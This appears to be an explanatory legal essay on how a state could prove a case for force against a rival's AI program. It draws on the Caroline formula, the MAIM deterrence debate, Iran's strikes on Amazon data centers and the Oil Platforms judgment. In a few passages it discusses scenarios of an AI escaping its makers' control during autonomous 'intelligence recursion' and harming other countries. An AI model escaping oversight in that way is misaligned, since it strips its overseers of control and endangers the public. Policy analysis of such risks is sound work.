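# Proving the case for force against a foreign AI program

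## The rules on force and the basic ideas of proof

Under international law, a state that attacks another is expected to justify the attack, and the justification depends on facts. When the target is an artificial intelligence (AI) program, the most important facts are in data centers and laboratories that the other state controls and may be hiding. How an attacker could prove its case, and how others could judge it, are questions of both law and evidence.

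Suppose a government bombs a rival state's building. It says the building was a secret data center where the rival was training a dangerous AI system that could have shut down other countries' power grids within weeks. The rival says the building ran an ordinary cloud service and that the strike killed forty of the staff. Other states have to decide whether to condemn the strike, so they ask the attacker for its evidence. It may have satellite pictures of an unusually large cooling plant and an intercepted phone call that it doesn't want to make public. Whether that is enough depends first on what the law requires the attacker to show.

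### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty to which nearly every state belongs, prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter's drafters added the words about territory to reassure weaker states, not to narrow the ban. An attacker might still argue that it disabled only one building and wanted nobody's territory. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018), the work of a committee of specialists from some twenty countries, rejects a similar argument made by advocates of humanitarian intervention.

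The Charter has two exceptions to its ban on force. The first is authorization by the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security. Under Articles 39 and 42, the Council can authorize force once it has found a threat to the peace and judged that milder measures, such as sanctions, would be inadequate. It need not wait for an attack, so it could in principle authorize a strike on a data center long before the AI inside harmed anyone. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, treats the lawfulness of preventive force with the Council's approval as beyond dispute. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. China and the United States are both permanent members, so the Council is very unlikely to authorize force by one against the other, which is the case people discuss most often.

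The other exception is self-defense. Article 51 preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The state must immediately report its actions to the Council in an "Article 51 letter". The International Law Association's committee thinks a state that sends no letter keeps its right, though the omission may count as evidence that it was not defending itself.

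Not every use of force is grave enough to be an armed attack. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, drew this distinction in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, and repeated it in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment. The exact threshold is unsettled. The committee sets it fairly low, so most uses of force likely to cause casualties or significant property damage would qualify. Even after an armed attack, a forceful response must be necessary, meaning no peaceful measure would have worked, and proportionate, meaning its harm must not outweigh its defensive purpose.

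### Acting before an attack

Building a data center is not an armed attack on any of these readings. A government that bombs one has to argue that the law allows it to strike first, and that argument is weaker the further off the danger is.

A state that has already been attacked can point to the attack as evidence that the enemy is able and willing to strike, and has only to predict whether it will do so again. Anticipatory self-defense is force against an attack that has not begun but is said to be imminent. Many scholars give Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in 1967 as the classic example. Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran, and Israel met little criticism at the UN. Preventive force is aimed at a danger that may develop later, when nobody can say where or when an attack would come. Deeks adds a category between the two, pre-emptive self-defense,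 for an attack that is not yet imminent but that a state has good reason to expect soon. Other writers use the same terms differently, which accounts for some of the disagreement in this field.

The categories differ largely in what the attacker knows. According to Deeks, anticipatory self-defense requires near certainty about the time, place and author of the coming attack, while preventive self-defense does not. She adds that observers may also regard a strike as preventive when the attacker lacks credible evidence that its target has the capacity and the intent to attack. Weak evidence can therefore move a claim from the category that many states accept to one that few do, which matters a good deal for secret programs.

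The usual test of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. On the night of 29 December 1837, British forces from Upper Canada seized and destroyed it in the Niagara River. British ministers could follow the dispute in a confidential print, Palmerston and Stevenson's *Correspondence between Viscount Palmerston & Mr. Stevenson*. The formula that lawyers still quote comes from letters that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote to the British envoy Lord Ashburton in 1842. Webster accepted that a state might defend itself in this way, but only where the need was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also wrote that the British government had "to show" that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. The *Caroline* formula therefore began as part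 of the injured state's demand for proof from the state that had used force.

Lawyers dispute how far the formula reaches today. One school, which includes Ian Brownlie and Louis Henkin, reads Article 51 as requiring that an armed attack occur first. Its members want a clear line, and they worry that states with a right to pre-empt will start attacking to forestall each other's pre-emptive strikes. The opposing school answers that the Charter preserved an "inherent" right, which before 1945 included the *Caroline* rule, later cited by the war crimes tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo. Deeks thought in 2015 that the stricter reading had become a minority view. Three years later, the International Law Association's committee saw growing support for a right to act against manifestly imminent attacks, but no clear majority on either side. It said only that there may be reason to accept force against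 a specific, imminent armed attack "based on objectively verifiable indicators". Under that standard, a government's private conviction would not be enough.

Others think the *Caroline* formula is too strict to be useful. The political scientist Michael Doyle has pointed out that almost no use of force in history would meet it. These critics would let a state act in its last window of opportunity, provided that the enemy has both the intent and the capacity to attack. The United States went further in its 2002 National Security Strategy and claimed a right to act even if the time and place of the attack remained uncertain. That position won very little support, and by 2016 American policy again required an imminent attack. Anyone defending a strike on a data center would probably use the window argument, saying that an AI might become impossible to stop at about the moment it became dangerous,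 but they would still have to show intent and capacity.

Two Israeli strikes on reactors are the nearest precedents. Governments strongly criticized the bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, partly because they saw no tangible threat from it yet. In 2007 Israel bombed a building near al Kibar in Syria and hardly anyone objected, although Syria was some time away from producing material for a weapon and the strike fell far short of satisfying the *Caroline* formula. Deeks notes that Iraq had built in the open and admitted international inspectors, while Syria had built in secret. She also notes that shortly after the Syrian strike the CIA produced a twelve-minute video and a long briefing, which made a strong case that the building was a reactor designed to make plutonium for weapons, and that inspectors later found uranium particles at the site. She doubts that these facts fully explain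 the contrast. One muted reaction does not change the law, but it suggests that secrecy can count against the target and that good evidence may soften the response to a strike that the formal rules would condemn.

### Burden and standard of proof

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit because, he says, she cracked the bathroom sink. She says the crack was there when she moved in, and neither has a photograph. The burden of proof determines who loses when neither can prove their account. If it lies on the landlord, he returns the money. Now suppose he finds a picture of the sink intact, taken a year before she arrived. It helps him, but another tenant lived there in between. The standard of proof is how sure a judge must be before ruling for him. A judge who only has to find his story more likely than not might accept it, but one who has to be nearly certain would rule against him.

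The attacker that bombed the data center claims self-defense, so it bears the burden of proof, much as Webster insisted that Britain did. It must establish its facts without having been inside the data center. If it cannot, it loses, even if the rival was lying about the cloud service.

Lawyers usually arrange the standards as a ladder, from weakest to strongest:

| Standard | What the evidence must do |
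|---|---|
| Prima facie | Support the claim, if the other side offers no answer |
| Preponderance of the evidence, or balance of probabilities | Make the claim more likely true than not |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Make the claim substantially more likely true than not |
| Conclusive evidence, close to the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt" | Leave no reasonable doubt |

Only the second rung has an obvious number, anything above 50 percent. The others depend on judgment, and two careful people can place the same evidence on different rungs.

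International law has not settled on one standard of proof for self-defense. Just Security's *Self-Defense in International Law* (2019) describes standards that differ widely. Judge Sergei Krylov, dissenting in the International Court's *Corfu Channel* case, wanted "clear and indisputable facts" before a state was held responsible. The United States, Britain and Australia, in speeches by their senior government lawyers in 2016 and 2017, asked only for a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent, a phrase they took from the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem. The Just Security analysis suggests that this may fall below even the balance of probabilities. The International Criminal Court uses a "reasonable basis" test to decide whether to open an investigation, which requires much less proof than a conviction.

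That reading may be too harsh, because Bethlehem's footnote requires "a high degree of confidence" in the conclusion, based on credible information. But a phrase that lawyers can read so differently does little to restrain a government that wants to act. The American and British governments were also confident about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and they were wrong, which shows why confidence is a poor substitute for evidence that others can examine.

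### Why the question has come up for AI

Some strategists now expect states to attack one another's AI projects. The best-known argument for this view is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The three argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten the survival of rival states whether or not the state that built it kept control. That state might dominate every rival, for instance by finding their nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any bid for sole control before it nears completion, and think the expectation of sabotage should deter the bid. They call this Mutual Assured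 AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers might tamper with training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished AI performs poorly and nobody is sure why. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. After that come open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, then physical strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. They consider physical strikes "likely unnecessary" and want states to improve their cyberattacks so they don't need to resort to strikes.

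MAIM is largely a forecast of what states will do. Under it, a state can expect to lose its project if any one rival believes that the project poses an unacceptable risk, and a rival can believe that sincerely and be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They want states to use the threat of sabotage as leverage for inspections, so that nobody has to rely on spying alone to decide whether an attack is justified, and so that data centers running consumer services aren't harmed. Still, they describe the sabotage as "preventive", and preventive force has the weakest legal footing without the Council's approval. A state that spoils a training run may never have to defend the act legally, since it need not admit to it, but if it bombed a data center, other states would almost certainly ask why.

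Some proposals are less violent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, also draws on the Cold War, but it proposes deterring conflict by making AI development more resilient. AGI here means artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks.

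Talk of intervention has become more specific. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). It recommends that American policymakers run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The press put it more bluntly, as in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). Jacob Stokes of CNAS said at an online event in early September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervention. That may be hard, since CNAS itself describes China's approach to AGI as mixed and still developing, and warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable.

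These are proposals from outside government. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly accused another of running a secret AI program dangerous enough to justify force. The recent public allegations against China instead concern influence campaigns that some people link to local opposition to American data centers, and a suspected intelligence operative's alleged attempt to target the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction*, published in November 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cautions that these episodes are not evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign.

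## Listing the facts that must be proved

The government that bombed the data center would probably say that its rival was secretly building an AI that was about to become dangerous. That statement contains at least seven claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. For example, a satellite picture of a huge cooling plant helps to show that a large computing site exists, but not who runs it, what the chips are doing or what the owner wants from the result.

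Taken apart, the accusation is that:

1. the program exists;
2. the state runs it, or controls whoever does;
3. it is building what the attacker alleges, and not some weaker or different AI;
4. the result would be dangerous, because the state would use it against others or would lose control of it;
5. the harm is imminent;
6. nothing short of force would stop it;
7. the chosen target matters to the program.

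A government can be confident of each of the seven claims and still be wrong about at least one. If it is 90 percent sure of each, and the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent. In practice they aren't independent, since one good source inside a laboratory might confirm several of them, and one liar might fake several. But the arithmetic is a good reason to examine the case claim by claim.

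How much of the list an attacker needs depends on its legal theory.

| Fact | Response to an armed attack | Anticipatory self-defense | Preventive force | Security Council authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program exists | Only if the program is the target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state runs or controls it | The state must be responsible for the attack | Yes | Yes | Not strictly |
| It is building what the attacker alleges | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the Council's satisfaction |
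| The result would be dangerous | No, though further attacks may be in question | Yes, through a specific armed attack | Yes, by hostile use or loss of control | Yes, by hostile use or loss of control |
| The harm is imminent | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing short of force would stop it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the Council must find milder measures inadequate |
| The target matters to the program | The target must matter to the defense | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the Council authorizes force only against the program |

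A state that has already been attacked can skip most of the forecasting, but it must prove the attack. If an AI-run cyberattack blacks out a country's hospitals, for example, the country must show that the damage was grave enough to count as an armed attack and that the rival was responsible. It must also show how the data center it wants to bomb relates to its own defense, a requirement that the International Court applied strictly in *Oil Platforms*.

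To justify anticipatory self-defense, a state must prove every fact on the list. Preventive force doesn't require proof of imminence, but the attacker has to forecast further ahead, which makes the danger harder to prove. Most states would also reject the theory even if every fact were true. The Security Council has more freedom because Article 39 requires a threat to the peace, whoever creates it, so a private laboratory that its own government couldn't restrain might qualify.

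### Capability and intent

Building AI is not an armed attack. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, the law professor Lubin finds that the UN Charter's rules barely restrain preparation for war, including the development of military AI. Moving ammunition up to a border may be an unlawful threat of force, and planting malware in another country's networks may violate its sovereignty, but both doctrines are vague and contested. Training a model on one's own soil is further from an attack than either. Unless an attack has already happened, the case for striking an AI program therefore rests on a prediction that one will.

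Some advocates of MAIM would dispute this. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself be considered an act of war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect that to change as officials grasp the stakes. They compare it to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

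They may be right about where opinion is heading. But "act of war" is not the Charter's test, and a government that relied on their argument would still have to show that its rival was seeking dominance, not just building AI that could make dominance possible. Evidence of capability includes chips, engineers and the performance of the latest model, while evidence of intent includes plans, orders and military doctrine. With AI, capability is unusually weak evidence of intent, because a model that can design drugs may also be able to find security holes in a power company's software. The rival may not even have formed an intent yet, since it need not have decided what it would do with a superintelligence it doesn't have.

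Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals can't risk waiting for evidence of intent. They write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. A defense ministry can reasonably plan this way, but as a rule of proof it would remove intent from the list of facts to be proved and expose any sufficiently capable state to attack. They also suggest that a rival would confirm its belligerent intentions if it kept hardening its data centers and refusing inspections through several rounds of escalation. This is weak evidence, because a state whose rivals have threatened to sabotage its data centers has an obvious defensive reason to harden them.

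Loss of control requires no hostile intent. Hendrycks and Khoja see a heightened risk of it during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors with little human oversight. An attacker making this case has to show that the AI would escape its makers' control and do serious harm abroad, which depends on how the AI behaves and how good the safeguards are. It doesn't have to show what the rival government wants, so even a sincere promise of peaceful use would not rebut the case.

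This kind of danger is hard to fit within self-defense, however, because even the looser alternatives to the *Caroline* formula assume an enemy that intends to attack. An AI that nobody controls might do as much damage as an invasion without anyone having ordered an attack. The Council would have less trouble addressing this danger, since a threat to the peace need not be deliberate.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that learning that an AI takeover is unrealistic may make deliberate misuse more probable. So a report that the rival's engineers have their AI firmly under control would weaken an accusation of recklessness and strengthen one of aggression. The attacker should therefore commit to one accusation or prove each separately. Otherwise it could switch accusations whenever the evidence turned against one, and the accused could never clear itself.

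### What an observer could point to

A missile launch is the decisive fact. A radar operator can say when it happened, where the missile came from and roughly where it is going, which settles the dispute about capability.

A nuclear weapons program is slower and more ambiguous, because reactors and enrichment plants also have civilian uses. But nobody can build a bomb without enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so an accuser can point to the material, or to a plant whose only sensible purpose is making it, and estimate how far the program has to go. This is why the uranium particles at al Kibar mattered, even though they fell well short of a bomb.

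Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium because both are scarce inputs that governments can track. The comparison is more useful for export controls than for proof. Weapons-grade uranium has few innocent uses, but chips that serve a bank's customers can be used to train a new model later the same day. Counting a program's chips gives a rough upper limit on what it could do, but doesn't show what it is doing.

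The start of an intelligence recursion is probably the best candidate for a decisive fact. Hendrycks and Khoja say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were engineering the next generation fully autonomously. They distinguish this from research in which AI only assists. But Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks even this line is fuzzy. A laboratory can hand over its research to AI one task at a time. A state can also add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that its rivals never see a jump that seems to warrant a response.

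A fast recursion would make this worse. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react, let alone assemble a case. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. That would leave time for an investigation if someone noticed when the recursion began.

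They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its jet but is still deterred by the uncertainty. This is a good defense of vague threats, but governments that judge a strike afterwards need to know what the target is accused of before they can decide whether it did it.

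### Whether superintelligence would give a decisive advantage

Most accusations of hostile use would depend on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state dominate all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance." A cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure but not disable its nuclear deterrent would give only subnuclear dominance. A state that used force and alleged only this lesser threat would have less to prove, but would find it harder to claim that its survival was at stake.

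The larger claim rests on the argument that superintelligence would speed up all military research, so a state with sole access to it could field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that powerful nations would see such a rival as "an imminent threat to their continued existence". They are predicting how governments would feel, and they use "imminent" in its everyday sense, whereas a lawyer would ask when the attack was coming. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, which alarmed the Soviet Union but did not amount to an armed attack on it.

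Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so neither may get sole access to anything for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning behind this sort of objection. People who expect a decisive advantage seem to imagine some level of AI that defeats everyone at the level below. If progress is more continuous, a state with level-30 AI might dominate one stuck at level 15 and gain nothing decisive over one at level 29. What matters is the size of the gap, and several things could keep it small:

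- Rivals can steal models. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level would stop a well-resourced state, AI companies generally reach level two or three.
- Rivals can also train their own models on a leading model's answers, a shortcut called distillation.
- Returns to more computing power may diminish, which makes catching up cheaper than pushing ahead.
- Military strength depends partly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and a clever AI still needs factories to build them.

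Delaney adds that nuclear deterrence might survive even superintelligence. States can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and a disarming attack that almost succeeded could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could be enough, because a country that automated its AI research might pull so far ahead in that time that its rivals never caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen if each AI finds better ways to train the next, though those gains might diminish too. They leave the question open, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle it before somebody tries.

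Delaney is about 70 percent confident that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence and nobody else has anything similar. This estimate of China's beliefs may help to predict a war, but even a sincere fear of disempowerment would not prove that it would happen.

An attacker that relied on decisive advantage would have to show how large the target's lead was, why it would grow, how it would turn into usable weapons and why nuclear deterrence would fail. To establish the lead, it would also have to describe its own AI. If China made this accusation against the United States, other governments would ask how good China's models were, and every sign that they were close behind would weaken the case. A country with a weaker AI industry, such as Russia, could more easily show that it was being left behind. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more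 reason to act, as do Hendrycks and Khoja.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iran's attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, are the closest thing so far to a real case. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. A few days later, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Banking, payment and food-delivery services failed across the region. The Intercept (2026) described the strikes as the first deliberate military attack on private data centers.

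Because a war was under way, the law of armed conflict governed the choice of targets. Those rules bind both sides, regardless of who was right to fight, so judging the targets didn't require Iran to prove an imminent danger. Most of the facts listed above no longer needed to be proved. The remaining question was whether these buildings mattered to the enemy's military effort.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by the lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, explains what an attacker would have to establish. A building becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon isn't enough, because the particular facility must be serving the military or be almost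 certain to do so later. Storing intelligence or running military AI would count, but having trained a language model before the war would not. The attacker must establish all this before striking, and must presume that the building is civilian if doubt remains.

Much more was publicly known about Amazon than about the buildings Iran hit. Amazon is one of four companies with a contract for the Pentagon's main cloud program, and it hosts the AI model Claude, which American forces reportedly used in the war. Just Security, however, found no public information that any military was using the buildings. American rules generally require contractors to keep government data in the United States or on military premises unless an official permits otherwise. But sending data over long distances takes time, so armed forces like to have AI processing close to the fighting. Some military use in the Gulf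 was therefore plausible, though plausibility alone does not prove the case for force.

Iran's explanations didn't fill the gap. According to Just Security, state television said the aim was "to identify the role" that the centers played in helping Iran's enemies fight and gather intelligence. Read literally, that means Iran attacked the centers to find out whether they were valid targets, and Buzatu (2026) stresses in *Bombing Clouds* that the law forbids attacking before checking. (In The Intercept's account, Iran wanted to highlight the centers' role, which is less damaging to its case.) *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran also argued that the American military used the centers for intelligence analysis and war simulations. That was at least the right kind of claim, because such a use would satisfy the test if proved.

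Iran's later justifications moved further from the test. China Daily (2026) reported that in April Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed an Amazon cloud center in Bahrain, called the company an "espionage" firm and presented the strike as retaliation for assassinations. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reports that in July the Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's infrastructure there with cruise missiles, this time because of an American attack on the unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin. Retaliation may explain why Iran was angry, but it is not evidence of what the servers were doing.

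The July claim also raises the question of advantage. BTW Media (2026) noted that AWS's Bahrain region was already offline from earlier damage and that the company's status page showed no new impact. According to Drecksler (2026), in *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles*, Bloomberg found damage at two Bahrain sites in satellite images but couldn't tell how severe it was. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon gave up in September on restoring some of the data. Although the public learned quite a lot about what the strikes had destroyed, it learned almost nothing about whether any of it had been military.

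The same problem arose on the other side. Hickey and colleagues say that American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) judged the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. It found too little information to conclude the same about the strikes on Tehran, but warned that they risked being unlawful. Any of the attackers may have had evidence that it did not disclose, so outsiders could not weigh it.

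Even a cooperative owner might not be able to settle such a dispute. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque to the companies that provide it. Providers move work between sites, and they often process military and civilian data on the same machines, separated by software.

The attacker must also prove that the dangerous work is still going on at the site. Amazon has an $11 billion data center in Indiana whose 500,000 chips helped to build Claude. Ioannis Kalpouzos of Harvard Law School was asked whether that makes it the equivalent of a bomb factory, and he said it depends on what the site is doing when the bomb hits. It could be a target if it were then fine-tuning a model for military operations, but past training would not make it one. An attacker that wanted to stop a hidden AI program in peacetime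 would need the same proof, because once the engineers had copied the finished model elsewhere, bombing the place that trained it would leave the AI intact.

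## How the International Court tested the evidence in Oil Platforms

American warships destroyed several Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, and the United States said it had acted in self-defense. Iran denied attacking anyone. The International Court of Justice's *Oil Platforms* judgment (2003) goes through the American evidence piece by piece and shows what can happen to a government's factual case when judges examine it years after the strike.

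### The ships and the platforms

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and the war lasted until the summer of 1988. In 1984 Iraq began to attack ships in the Persian Gulf, notably tankers carrying Iranian oil. Over the next four years missiles, mines, aircraft and gunboats hit merchant ships and warships of many nationalities, in what became known as the Tanker War. The United States blamed Iran for more than 200 attacks on neutral shipping. Iran admitted only to incidents with ships that had refused a proper request to stop and be searched. It suggested that Iraq was responsible for the rest and wanted to draw other countries into the war.

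Kuwait feared for its tankers and asked the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to put some of them under their own flags. Eleven ships moved to the American flag, and in July 1987 the US Navy began escorting them.

On 16 October 1987 a missile hit one of the eleven tankers, the *Sea Isle City*, near a Kuwaiti oil terminal and injured six of the crew. Three days later four American destroyers approached Iran's Reshadat oil complex and radioed the people on one platform to leave. American forces shelled the platform, searched it and blew up what was left. They then did much the same to a second platform, which was not in the original plan and which a Pentagon spokesman reportedly called a "target of opportunity".

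The other incident involved an American warship, the USS *Samuel B. Roberts*. On 14 April 1988 it hit a mine off Bahrain, outside any country's territorial waters. The explosion injured ten sailors and badly damaged the ship, but killed nobody. Four days later, American forces attacked two more Iranian oil complexes, Salman and Nasr. The attacks were part of a larger operation, Praying Mantis, which also destroyed two Iranian frigates.

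### A trade treaty and two letters

The Court can hear a case only if both states have consented. When Iran sued in 1992, it found American consent in a treaty of "amity" that the two countries had signed in 1955. The treaty referred disputes about its meaning to the Court, and one clause guaranteed "freedom of commerce and navigation" between the two territories. Neither government had mentioned the treaty at the time of the attacks on the platforms, but because the lawsuit relied on it, a dispute about naval attacks had to be argued as one about the oil trade.

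The same treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests", and the United States relied mainly on that exception. It argued that the exception was wider than self-defense, so the Court did not have to decide whether the attacks were self-defense. The Court disagreed, reasoning that two countries that had promised each other "firm and enduring peace" could hardly have meant to permit unlawful force. A measure involving force therefore had to meet the ordinary law of self-defense.

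The United States failed that test, but Iran also lost. Iraq had bombed the Reshadat platforms, so they were already out of action when the United States attacked them. By the time of the second attack, an American embargo had stopped direct imports of Iranian crude. The Court therefore found that the attacks had not interrupted any commerce between the two countries, and it awarded Iran nothing. The judges voted fourteen to two for these rulings against both sides. The Court also dismissed an American counterclaim about Iranian attacks on shipping, because none of the ships the United States listed had been trading or sailing between the two countries.

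The United States had reported both operations to the Security Council in Article 51 letters, and those letters largely determined what it later had to prove. It sent the first on 19 October 1987, the day of the first operation. In it, the American ambassador stated as fact that Iranian forces had fired the missile, a Silkworm, from Iranian-occupied Iraqi territory. He called this the latest in a series of unlawful armed attacks on the United States. He also wrote that forces on the platform had tracked American convoys by radar, coordinated minelaying, helped small boats attack neutral ships and fired at American helicopters. Sixteen years later, the Court quoted the letter and looked for evidence to support its claims.

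The second letter claimed "conclusive evidence" that the mines near the *Samuel B. Roberts* had been made recently in Iran. Even if that was right, it didn't establish who had laid them. The letter also claimed that Iran had meant the mines to damage or sink American vessels, which is much harder to prove than where they were made.

The letters also mentioned attacks on other countries' ships. But the United States never claimed to be defending those countries, which would have required their request, so it had to show that it had been attacked itself. Higgins (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, objected to how much weight the Court put on the letters. In her view, the Court had in effect told the United States that, having reported its acts as self-defense, it was "to be judged on that, and that alone". The case came to center on two damaged ships instead of the wider damage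 that the Tanker War did to the oil trade.

Her point was about how to read treaties, but it is also a practical warning for any government about to bomb a target. The government has to write its letter almost at once, when it may know very little, and the letter commits it to particular facts.

### The missile

The Court placed the burden of proof on the United States. To justify its attacks on the platforms, the United States had to show that Iran was responsible for attacks against it, that those attacks were grave enough to count as armed attacks, that its response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets.

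Nobody had recovered any piece of the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*, so the United States relied on indirect evidence. It argued that the missile was a Silkworm, a Chinese-made cruise missile launched from land, and that Iran held working Silkworm sites on the Fao peninsula, which it had captured from Iraq in 1986. It added that a witness had seen the missile coming from that direction and that Silkworms fly straight until they near their target. If all of these claims were true, Iran had almost certainly fired the missile.

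The United States offered satellite and aerial pictures of the sites, with an expert's report. Iran admitted capturing three Iraqi missile sites but said the fighting had wrecked them, and its own experts said the installations in the pictures looked nothing like a normal Silkworm site. The Court studied the images alongside both sides' reports and did not find them clear enough to show that Iran had missile-firing equipment there.

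The witness was a Kuwaiti officer who said he had watched the missile go by. The Court found several things wrong with his statement:

- He gave it in May 1997, almost ten years after the event.
- He had not seen the launch, which was too far away, or the impact. He saw a missile pass overhead and said that the ship was struck "minutes later".
- He had signed the statement in English and in Arabic, and the Arabic text did not give the missile's bearing, which was the reason for having his evidence at all.

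The Court concluded that it could not rely on the officer. He could not explain the missing bearing in person because both governments had decided not to call witnesses at the hearings. It is also easy to overstate such a witness's evidence. Green's critical article on the judgment, *The Oil Platforms Case*, does so by describing the officer as claiming to have seen the launch.

The experts also disagreed about how a Silkworm flies. The Americans put its range at about 105 kilometers and said it kept a straight course until its guidance system locked on to a target. Iran put the range at 95 kilometers at most and said the missile could follow a curve or a dog-leg, in which case its bearing over Kuwait would be weak evidence of where it was launched. The Court declined to choose between them because several models existed and there was no direct evidence of which type had hit the ship. American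 analysts had examined fragments from similar attacks earlier in 1987, but the Court called evidence about other missiles "suggestive, but no more".

The remaining evidence concerned Iran's attitude and reputation. About three months before the attack, Ali Khamenei, then Iran's president, had announced that Iran would attack the United States if it did not "leave the region". The Court thought this plainly insufficient to show that Iran was responsible for any later attack. The United States also pointed out that Lloyd's Maritime Information Service, the General Council of British Shipping and *Jane's Intelligence Review* had all blamed Iran at the time. The Court replied that it did not know what sources they had relied on. It repeated a warning from its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment that many reports of a fact may come from one source, in which case they have "no greater value as evidence than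 the original source".

Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile from a ship, an aircraft or a site of its own on Fao. The United States replied that its radar planes had seen no Iraqi military aircraft over the northern Gulf at the time, and that its satellite pictures showed no Iraqi launch site in the area. The Court never decided whether Iran's explanation was sound, because the burden of proof lay on the United States alone. A reader who concludes from this evidence that Iran probably fired the missile still cannot tell whether that would have met the Court's standard of proof.

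### The mine and the platforms

The evidence about the mine was much better. In the days after the explosion, American, Belgian and Dutch forces found other mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers. The numbers matched those on mines aboard the *Iran Ajr*, a ship that American forces had boarded the previous year and said they had caught laying mines. Iran accepted that the ship was carrying mines but said it was only transporting them elsewhere. The United States also had evidence that Iran had laid mines well beyond the one channel where it admitted doing so.

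The Court called the matching numbers "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It noted that both Iran and Iraq were laying mines in the Gulf, so proof that Iran had laid others did not settle who had laid this one. It gave little further explanation. Iraq might have captured and reused Iranian mines, or an Iraqi mine might have drifted among Iran's, but the Court did not discuss how likely either was.

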